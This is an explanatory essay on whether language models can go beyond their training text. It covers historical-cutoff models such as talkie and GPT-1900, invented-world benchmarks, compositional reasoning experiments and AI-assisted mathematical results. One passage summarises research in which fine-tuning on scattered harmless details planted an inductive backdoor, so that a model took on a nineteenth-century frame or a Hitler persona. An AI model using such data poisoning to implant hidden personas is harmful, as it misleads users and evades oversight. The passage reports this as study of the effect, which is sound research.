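The hidden games resemble the public ones, and developers can train models on games of this kind. Frieder's system did use some weights from reinforcement learning. But if a critic therefore counts every small game with unknown rules as close to the training material, "close" means only that the model has practised working out procedures for itself, and no longer that the training text showed it the procedure it needs. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

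## Tests on material the training text could not contain

Outsiders can't check what OpenAI's models were trained on before they played the ARC-AGI-3 games. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on text written before a certain date and testing it on something people invented later. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier can't have memorised a program in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991.

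### Python for a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model of this kind. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

A series of models trained on the old text attempted Python problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if any attempt worked.

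In one problem, the prompt contains a function that encodes a word by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy". The task is to write the function that decodes it. If we number the letters from 0 to 25, the two functions are

$$\text{encode}(x) = (x+5) \bmod 26 \qquad \text{decode}(x) = (x-5) \bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" makes the alphabet wrap around, so that "z" becomes "e". The model copied the encoding function and changed one character, a plus to a minus.

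Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The edit gives their view some support, because the line of code has two plus signs and the model had to change the right one. The other turns a number back into a letter, and changing it would have broken the program. But a model that made the correct edit in only 1% of its attempts would still have a 63% chance of passing if given 100 attempts. The old text had no Python, but it surely had many arithmetic books that explain how subtraction undoes addition, and ciphers of this type go back to Julius Caesar. So the model had probably seen the procedure in training, though not in Python notation.

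Every program that worked was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. Models with the same design trained on web text, which includes a lot of code, did far better. The models trained on old text improved slowly but steadily with scale.

Part of their weakness comes from scanning errors rather than the date of the text. The software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "Emerald Cit4" for "Emerald City". In controlled tests with the same amount of computing, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on modern web text. The twin did better on general knowledge,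 but about half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

### Leaks from later years

Keeping later facts out of a model is difficult. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and could list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training text through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Training a model to hold conversations can also introduce later material. Levine and colleagues had Claude grade talkie's answers, and the smaller version wrote in listicles after this stage.

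These leaks probably don't explain the Python results. A stray history book wouldn't teach a model to program, and if many programming manuals had leaked in, the models should have been able to write programs longer than one line. Leaks are a bigger problem for tests of scientific discovery, where a single misdated page could contain the whole answer.

It is also hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether text from after its cutoff leaked into its training. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It did less well on events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, as one would expect if its training text contained little about them. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, shows that a drop like this can have other causes. Several models predicted the later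 years of a Chinese dynastic history less well than the earlier ones, whether or not their training text stopped in 1840. One had been trained on a collection that included the history itself.

Researchers can reduce leaks during the later stages of training. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built the practice answers for their model, TypewriterLM, only from words that occur in the historical documents. They also wrote a test with 2,344 events to check whether the model knows what it should and doesn't know what came later.

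All of these models are small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which adds a set of Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several others.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Between 1913 and 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
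| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion |

Llama 3.1 405B, by comparison, was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. In April, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie, with 13 billion parameters, among the largest historical models.

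### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder task than writing Python. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI).

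A model with a 1911 cutoff could have read Einstein's 1907 paper, which proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and his 1911 paper, which used that idea to predict that gravity bends light. The model would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which took Einstein another four years, so success would be remarkable. But it wouldn't refute Zahavy, whose claim is about reaching the 1907 idea. To test that claim, researchers would need a cutoff before 1907.

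They would also have to decide how much to tell the system. In a careful version of the test, independent experts would choose a discovery that the developers hadn't prepared for. The system could ask for experiments, and the experts would supply any results that scientists of the time could have obtained. But the experts would still have to give the system a problem, and a well-chosen problem can reveal part of the answer. If they ask it to explain why light below a certain frequency never knocks electrons out of a metal, they have already picked, out of hundreds of puzzles, the one that turned out to matter.

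Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something like this in a project called Machina Mirabilis, using a model he trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarises a report on the project in *Nature*. Hla hoped the model would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. Most of its attempts failed, and it often imitated the style of old physics texts without showing that it understood how the phenomena were related.

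The remark about pulses is close to part of Einstein's 1905 explanation, in which light delivers its energy in packets. The other part is a formula for the energy of a packet,

$$E = h\nu$$

where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. The formula explains why dim blue light can release electrons from a metal when bright red light can't: each blue packet carries more energy, and an electron normally absorbs one packet at a time. Separate pulses without this link to frequency explain very little. The general idea that light comes in pieces was also available to the model, since Newton had argued for particles of light and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory at length.

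Hla's prompts also gave the model a lot of help. For general relativity, he included the thought experiment of the lift, in which a person inside a closed lift can't tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. Zahavy thinks a language model couldn't reach this idea. Because the prompt supplied it, even a perfect answer would have shown only that the model could work out its consequences. Hla had also trained some versions for this kind of task. He trained one of them, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, with reinforcement learning on observations that conflict with nineteenth-century physics, according to its description. This training gave the model practice in looking for contradictions, which Einstein had to notice for himself.

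Leaks were a problem here as well. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and Hla trained a separate series of models without it.

The failures are weak evidence about language models in general. GPT-1900 has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B and trained on less than a six-hundredth as much text. Nobody would expect a modern model of that size, with that little training, to do original physics, so we can't attribute GPT-1900's failure to its lack of twentieth-century text. Nearly all the physicists of 1905 also failed to find relativity. People who think models succeed only near their training material would predict failure here, and so would people who disagree. Success by a small model with a clean cutoff and a neutral prompt would be very strong evidence against that view.

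A large modern model would be more capable, but it has already learned the answers, and removing the names from a problem may not hide the answers from it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with a 20-billion-parameter model. In each of five episodes, the model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the facts. In one, Einstein and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz used much the same mathematics, but Lorentz took it to describe the effects of an invisible medium, the aether, while Einstein took it to describe space and time.

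| Episode | With names | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

Without names, the model did no better overall than the 50% expected from guessing. It still got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the formula (1 − v²)<sup>−1/2</sup> whatever the symbols were called. But names also helped with the two invented episodes, which the model can't have remembered from history, so some of the drop must come from losing the hints that meaningful names give. Losing those hints would make the problem harder for a person too.

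### Finding the laws of invented worlds

Artificial worlds with hidden laws avoid the difficulty of hiding past discoveries from AI systems, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends them as an alternative to historical tests. It adds that if AI succeeded in such worlds but still found no comparable theories in the real one, part of the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test.

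*Unsatz* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with 80 worlds from 20 domains, compared with the three worlds with altered physics in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had struggled. A model chooses which experiments to pay for, studies the results and writes a program to predict the results of new ones. It isn't told what form the law takes. The test's name comes from "ansatz", an assumed form for a solution.

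GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 worlds without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while a set of older statistical methods and neural networks, given up to three sets of data per world, together solved 14. So the best current models can often find a law that nobody has written down, and do so much better than programs that only fit curves to data.

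A model can fail because it ran the wrong experiments or because it drew the wrong conclusions from good ones. To separate the two, the researchers took the true law, left its numerical constants blank, and filled them in using only the experiments the failing model had run. In 268 of 490 failures, the resulting program passed the hidden tests. In those cases, the model had enough data but hadn't found the right equations.

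In the reverse test, they took the equations of models that had failed in worlds GPT-6 Astra solved and fitted them to the data from GPT-6 Astra's experiments. Only 11 of 197 passed, so a wrong law rarely passed even with better data.

Many of the worlds have hidden quantities that affect the results. In an invented example, a tank might drain at a speed that depends on a valve whose position the model can't measure. When four models repeated 18 worlds, they still failed to find the governing equations in 55 of 72 attempts, even with every hidden quantity recorded. They also chose between versions of a law by how well each fitted the data they already had, when they should have tested which one better predicted a new experiment.

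This partly supports Zahavy, since the models most often failed at thinking of a new explanatory law. It also counts against a strong version of his claim, because GPT-6 Astra thought of such a law in 48 worlds. He could answer that the new laws consist of familiar mathematical parts, and that the models only had to find the right combination.

### Counting combinations

That answer treats combining familiar parts as a lesser ability. A well-known argument from 2023 treats it as evidence that a model has gone beyond its training text. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, picked several language skills at random, such as using a metaphor or a particular kind of logical argument, along with a topic such as gardening. They then asked a model for a short text on the topic that showed all the skills. The number of ways to choose five skills from a list of 100 is

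$$\binom{100}{5}=\frac{100\times 99\times 98\times 97\times 96}{5\times 4\times 3\times 2\times 1}=75{,}287{,}520$$

With 100 topics, this gives more than 7.5 billion tasks. Yu and colleagues argued that the training text couldn't contain examples of most of them, so a model that does well on randomly chosen tasks must be combining skills in ways it hasn't seen. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which they took as a sign that it was more than a stochastic parrot.

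The large number of tasks isn't enough by itself, because a training text of 15 trillion tokens contains about 250 billion passages of 60 tokens, more than 30 for each task. The argument also depends on the skills being rare. Suppose each skill and each topic occurs in one passage in 100, independently of the others. A given combination of five skills and a topic then occurs in one passage in a trillion, so the training text should contain 0.25 examples of it on average. If each skill occurs in one passage in 50 instead, the average rises to eight. Skills also tend to occur together, as irony and exaggeration do, which makes some combinations much more common than this calculation suggests.

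A combination of skills may be easy to produce even if it is absent from the training text. A model that can write one sentence with a metaphor and another with a logical argument can show both skills by putting the sentences side by side. A length limit makes this harder because one sentence then has to do both jobs. Even a table of word pairs can produce endless new combinations, but GPT-4's made sense, so it did more than such a table. The number of combinations rules out stored answers, but it doesn't show how hard the parts were to join or how much the model had to work out for itself.

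### Steps that have to fit together

A test is better when the order of the steps matters and each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose one function reverses a word and another doubles its last letter. Applied to "cat" in that order, they give "tac" and then "tacc". In the opposite order, they give "catt" and then "ttac". A model can't get either final answer by putting the functions' separate results for "cat", "tac" and "catt", side by side.

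Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions of roughly this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of functions, rewarding only correct final answers. The model learned to carry out combinations it hadn't practised, including chains longer than any in this stage of training. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual steps. Training the model to predict the text of correct solutions to the same problems had none of these effects.

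This is a clear case of a model succeeding at something absent from its training text, because the researchers had invented the functions. It also bears on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, since the model already knew the individual functions but could not combine them. However, someone had to choose training problems that rewarded combining them.

In mathematics the results are weaker. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning and tested them on three kinds of problem, using categories borrowed from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. The models improved a good deal on harder problems of the kind they had trained on, only a little on problems that combined skills they had learned separately, and hardly at all on problems where the familiar method didn't work and they needed a different one. Joining two methods in mathematics is usually harder than applying one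 string function after another, because the solver has to see where one method should stop and the other begin.

Models can also fail to combine two simple facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts. For example, one document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in Detroit. The models could say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they knew both facts. They could answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document.

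This limit depends on how the model learned the facts. In the Dallas example, Claude used Texas as an intermediate step without writing it out, but facts about Dallas and Texas appear in many forms across a huge number of training documents. The invented facts appeared only in a short period of extra training. Balesni and colleagues found that models could sometimes join an invented fact to an ordinary one, so the limit isn't a general inability to take two steps silently. Writing out the steps removes it in this case.

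### A city known only by its distances

In the two-fact experiment, each document stated its fact openly. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) hid a fact so that no single document contained it. They trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code, such as City 50337, then asked it questions about that city.

For example, a city about 340 km from London could be anywhere on a circle around London. If it is also about 880 km from Berlin, it must be at one of the two points where the circles around London and Berlin cross. Its distance from Madrid, about 1,050 km, identifies it as Paris. A person would draw the circles on a map, with all the distances in view. The model was trained on the distances in separate examples, and none of them were in the prompt when the researchers questioned it.

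The model could still name the city as Paris and use that fact to answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models that had seen only the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Models that had seen only pairs of numbers, such as an input of 4 and an output of 11, could sometimes state the rule that connected them. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated rules.

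Training may explain why a model can combine dozens of distances but not two facts about a married couple. Every distance pushes the weights towards treating City 50337 as located where Paris is, since that lowers the penalty on all the examples at once. Nothing in the separate documents about Russ and Hay pushes the model to connect Russ with Detroit, because each document is already easy to predict without the connection.

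Later experiments found the same effect with less obvious clues. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. In unrelated conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by mentioning the telegraph as a recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 harmless details that match Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. None of the details identifies him by itself, but the model took on his persona. Each model acted on a conclusion that was not stated in any of its training examples.

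Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of many such results in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They found that the extra training often amounts to adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, which pushes the model towards a concept it already has. When they trained only such a set of numbers and left the weights unchanged, they got the same surprising behaviour. On this account, the model only needs to find which of its existing concepts fits all the scattered clues, without a long chain of hidden reasoning.

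The city experiment doesn't test whether a model can work out the location of a city that its training text never described. The text mentioned Paris many times, so once training had linked the code to Paris, the model already had everything else it needed. Researchers could instead invent a city in the middle of the Atlantic, give it a code, train the model on distances that fit that location, and ask how far the city is from a port that the training examples never mentioned. No city in the training text would fit those distances, so the model could answer only by working out a location.

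## AI results that were new to mathematics

The training text also shouldn't contain the answer to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody has found it yet. But people sometimes believe a problem is open when someone has already solved it. In October 2025 this mistake led an OpenAI executive to announce discoveries that the company's model hadn't made.

### Solutions that already existed

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered one of those listed as open into ChatGPT to check the literature, and it referred him to an existing solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

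Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He later deleted the post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found papers he didn't know about. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant that he personally knew of no solution.

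In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet as its own. This criticism is fair to Weil's post but less fair to the model, whose answer to Sawhney had included the source of the solution. In a post quoted by Marcus, another OpenAI researcher had written that GPT-5 solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". OpenAI's own collection of such work, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), lists the Erdős problems under "deep literature search".

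The solutions were useful to Bloom but not new to mathematics. Scientific American reported that AI tools later helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", again mostly by searching the literature. In many cases, though, the models combined existing theorems into new or better solutions. Crediting a model with a discovery therefore requires checking that no earlier paper contains it. This is easiest for famous problems, since a published solution would have been hard to miss.

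### Points at distance one

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős found that a grid can have more pairs of points exactly 1 apart if we choose a longer distance between its points and shrink the grid until that distance equals 1. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting both orders of each sum and all combinations of plus and minus signs.

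| Square of the distance | Points at that distance | Pairs per point in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 | 16 |

Longer distances need larger grids, so the gain is slow. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs is about

$$n^{\,1+C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant C. As n grows, log log n also grows, very slowly, so the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 for every arrangement of points, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

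In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. It showed that, for some fixed δ greater than 0 and arbitrarily large n, n points can be arranged to give at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014 (OpenAI, 2026). With that exponent, the average number of pairs per point doubles each time the number of points is multiplied by about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. On Erdős's grid, by contrast, each doubling takes a larger factor than the last.

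### How the new arrangement works

We can write the points of a grid as Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers 5 is not prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 and 17 factor in the same way. For each prime that factors like this, we can choose either of the two factors, so each new one doubles the counts in the table.

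The OpenAI model used larger number systems, called number fields. A field's degree is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, so numbers of the form a + bi have degree 2. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a sequence of fields of higher and higher degree 2f, in each of which the single prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors.
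2. Choose factors from each pair. The number of possible choices grows exponentially with f, and enough of them lead to numbers of length exactly 1.
3. Treat each number in the field as a point with f complex coordinates, and keep the points in a bounded region. Adding one of the numbers of length 1 to a point often gives another point in the region.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. A complex number is a point in the plane, so this puts all the points in the plane, where each such addition gives two points one unit apart.

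If this produces at most A<sup>f</sup> points and at least B<sup>f</sup> pairs, counting each pair from both ends, then the exponent is at least

$$\frac{\log B^f}{\log A^f}=\frac{\log B}{\log A}$$

The degree cancels out, so if B is larger than A, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount however many points there are. In the worked example, that amount is about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>.

Numbers in fields of high degree usually lie further apart, which could leave fewer points and pairs in the region and cancel the gain. Golod and Shafarevich had already shown how to build infinite sequences of fields in which the spacing stays bounded. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built such sequences with infinitely many primes that split completely, which is more than the proof needs. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about choosing factors, but for another purpose, and others had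 used these sequences of fields to design codes and pack spheres.

Alon and colleagues identify letting the field's degree grow without limit as a novel ingredient. Sawin explains why people were unlikely to try it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one other field and take more and more of its points, but this gives essentially Erdős's bound for every field, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor to the paper, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

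The model's proof was correct but more complicated than necessary. It used many primes, and Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version has 14,831 lines and assumes only two results from earlier work.

### How hard the step was

The nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper agreed that the result was impressive but differed on how original it was. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom called the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's. He wrote that to find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the relevant theory. Melanie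 Matchett Wood believed that if someone had asked a group of experts like the paper's contributors to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time the contributors spent studying the model's.

Timothy Gowers suggested a way to measure the difficulty of a proof. Suppose an expert would need k bits of hints to find it, and would then take time t to work out the details. The difficulty is then something like

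$$2^k+t$$

because an expert without hints could try all 2<sup>k</sup> possible sequences of them. For the unit distance problem, one hint might be to look for a counterexample and another to try fields of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that the full sequence would be fairly short. He thought a longer one would be needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related question of Erdős's, about how many different distances a set of points must have, because it involved several surprising ideas.

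A measure like this could help determine how far a model has gone beyond its training text, since it doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded. But no one has made it precise, and Gowers said he was speculating wildly. Estimates made after reading a proof are also likely to be too low because, as Tsimerman said in the same paper, it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

### Three points with the same image

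The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn the coordinates of a point into new coordinates using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes this by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which a map stretches volume near a point, with a minus sign if the map also produces a mirror image. Where the determinant is zero, the map folds or crushes space.

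The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original one. Ott-Heinrich Keller stated it in 1939 for any number of dimensions. Several well-known mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain errors, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer and noted that Alpöge had credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The map turns (x, y, z) into three numbers:

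$$\begin{aligned}
F_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
F_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
F_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these points, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1&=-\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2}+\tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14\\
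F_2&=-\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0\\
F_3&=2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0
\end{aligned}$$

No map can undo this, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

We also have to check that the determinant is constant. Multiplying everything out works, but *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes a shorter way, building the map in steps and multiplying the volume factors of the steps. Let u = 1 + xy, g = 2 − 3xy − x²z and w = gu. Then let P = −3w² + 4w + 2g and Q = −w³ + w² + gw.

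| Step | Volume factor |
|---|---|
| Replace (x, y, z) with (x, g, u) | x³ |
| Replace u with w = gu | g |
| Replace (x, g, w) with (gx, P, Q) | 2g² |
| Divide P by gx, and Q by (gx)² | 1/(gx)³ |

The factors multiply to 2. The steps produce F₃, F₂ and F₁ in that order, and reversing the order changes the sign, so the determinant is −2. This calculation doesn't work where gx is zero, but the determinant is a polynomial that equals −2 everywhere else, so it must equal −2 there too.

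The mathematician David Speyer worked out the geometric meaning of the steps a few days after the announcement. The point (P, Q) lies on a line tangent to a certain curve, where w determines the line and g determines how far along it the point lies. A typical point in the plane lies on three such lines, so three choices of g and w lead to it. The lines through a point merge only when the point is on the curve, where g is zero, and the final division sends those cases to infinity. Gao calls the mechanism "strikingly classical".

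### What was new about the Jacobian map

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explained why trying polynomials at random was very unlikely to find the map. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each. The Jacobian determinant of such a map could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them have to be zero.

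Tao also found his own explanation for why the map works. A typical cubic polynomial of the kind he uses is a product of three linear factors, so it can be split into one linear factor and one quadratic in three ways, which is why three points can have the same image. With the right restriction, the space of such pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could prove this but not explain it to his satisfaction.

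Arno van den Essen had worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the polynomial x + x²y, which can't be part of a counterexample in two dimensions. He extends it to x + x²y + x³z and makes the simplest choice at each later step, using only elementary algebra. He arrives at Alpöge's map, with the variables rescaled.

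So the discovery required no recent mathematics, and in principle someone could have made it decades ago. But van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed, and he chose his starting point after seeing that the last part of Alpöge's map had a similar form. Without that knowledge, a mathematician following the same route would have had no reason to expect it to produce a counterexample.

It's hard to say what the model did that was new, since Alpöge hadn't described his prompts or the model's output when Monash Lens wrote about the result. We can be more confident that the model didn't copy the map, because anyone who saw a counterexample in print could have checked it in minutes, and the news would have spread quickly. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the announcement and getting a firm answer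 that no one had found a counterexample.

### The results of October and November

Later results were more numerous and often harder to read. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made progress on about one in eleven. Many of the others may be beyond its reach, but few mathematicians could make progress on 372 open problems in a lifetime.

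On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as a paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code the next day and found every step valid.

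Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result in his field so far that year, though he was judging its importance rather than its originality.

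In May, Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea. The November results are proofs of general statements, so a lucky example can't explain them.

It is less clear whether they contain major new ideas. Tao had said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's search. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, thinks the proof almost certainly contains new connections or techniques that no one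 has found yet. Nobody has read the whole proof, so both views are still guesses.

Sometimes it's also unclear whose ideas a model used. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow followed a method similar to the one Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used on a related problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster said that news of their result had reached OpenAI before it developed its proof, but OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the proof.

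### Whether recombination counts as discovery

Many of these facts support the view that the models recombined known techniques. The ingredients of the unit distance proof came from earlier papers, and the Jacobian map depends on old ideas about curves and tangents. François Charton, an AI engineer quoted by Physics World, says that language models are good at finding similar problems and proofs in past literature. This view also helps explain which problems the models solved, since both had solutions that used familiar tools in ways few people had tried.

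But if a proof that uses known ingredients can't count as new, then Erdős's own 1946 result wasn't new either. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains that he took a square grid and applied facts about sums of two squares that number theorists had long known, including a theorem of Jacobi's. Mathematicians regarded the result as a discovery for eighty years. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the companion paper, compares the OpenAI proof to short, clever human solutions of well-known problems, such as Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Those proofs would also fail to count as new by this standard.

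A critic can reply with a higher standard, such as introducing a tool that later solves many other problems. Guth and Katz met that standard, according to Gowers, but the unit distance proof probably doesn't. The standard is reasonable, but very few published papers meet it, so a model that falls short of it may still be as original as most mathematicians.

A proof can both provide a new idea and extend existing ones, so people can describe the same result either way. In August an unreleased version of Claude proved a result about the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Anthropic wrote that the result showed how AI can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

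The discoveries were new to mathematics, but it's less certain how new the procedures behind them were to the models. Mathematicians often generalise a construction by moving to a larger number system, and the training text must contain many examples of this. It didn't contain this sequence of moves for this problem. Outsiders also can't tell which methods the models practised during reinforcement learning.

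The results rule out the claim that language models can only repeat or rephrase what people have already found. They also refute the idea that a system trained on human writing can never do better than people, at least when its training also includes reinforcement learning. According to Noga Alon, the unit distance model did what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do".

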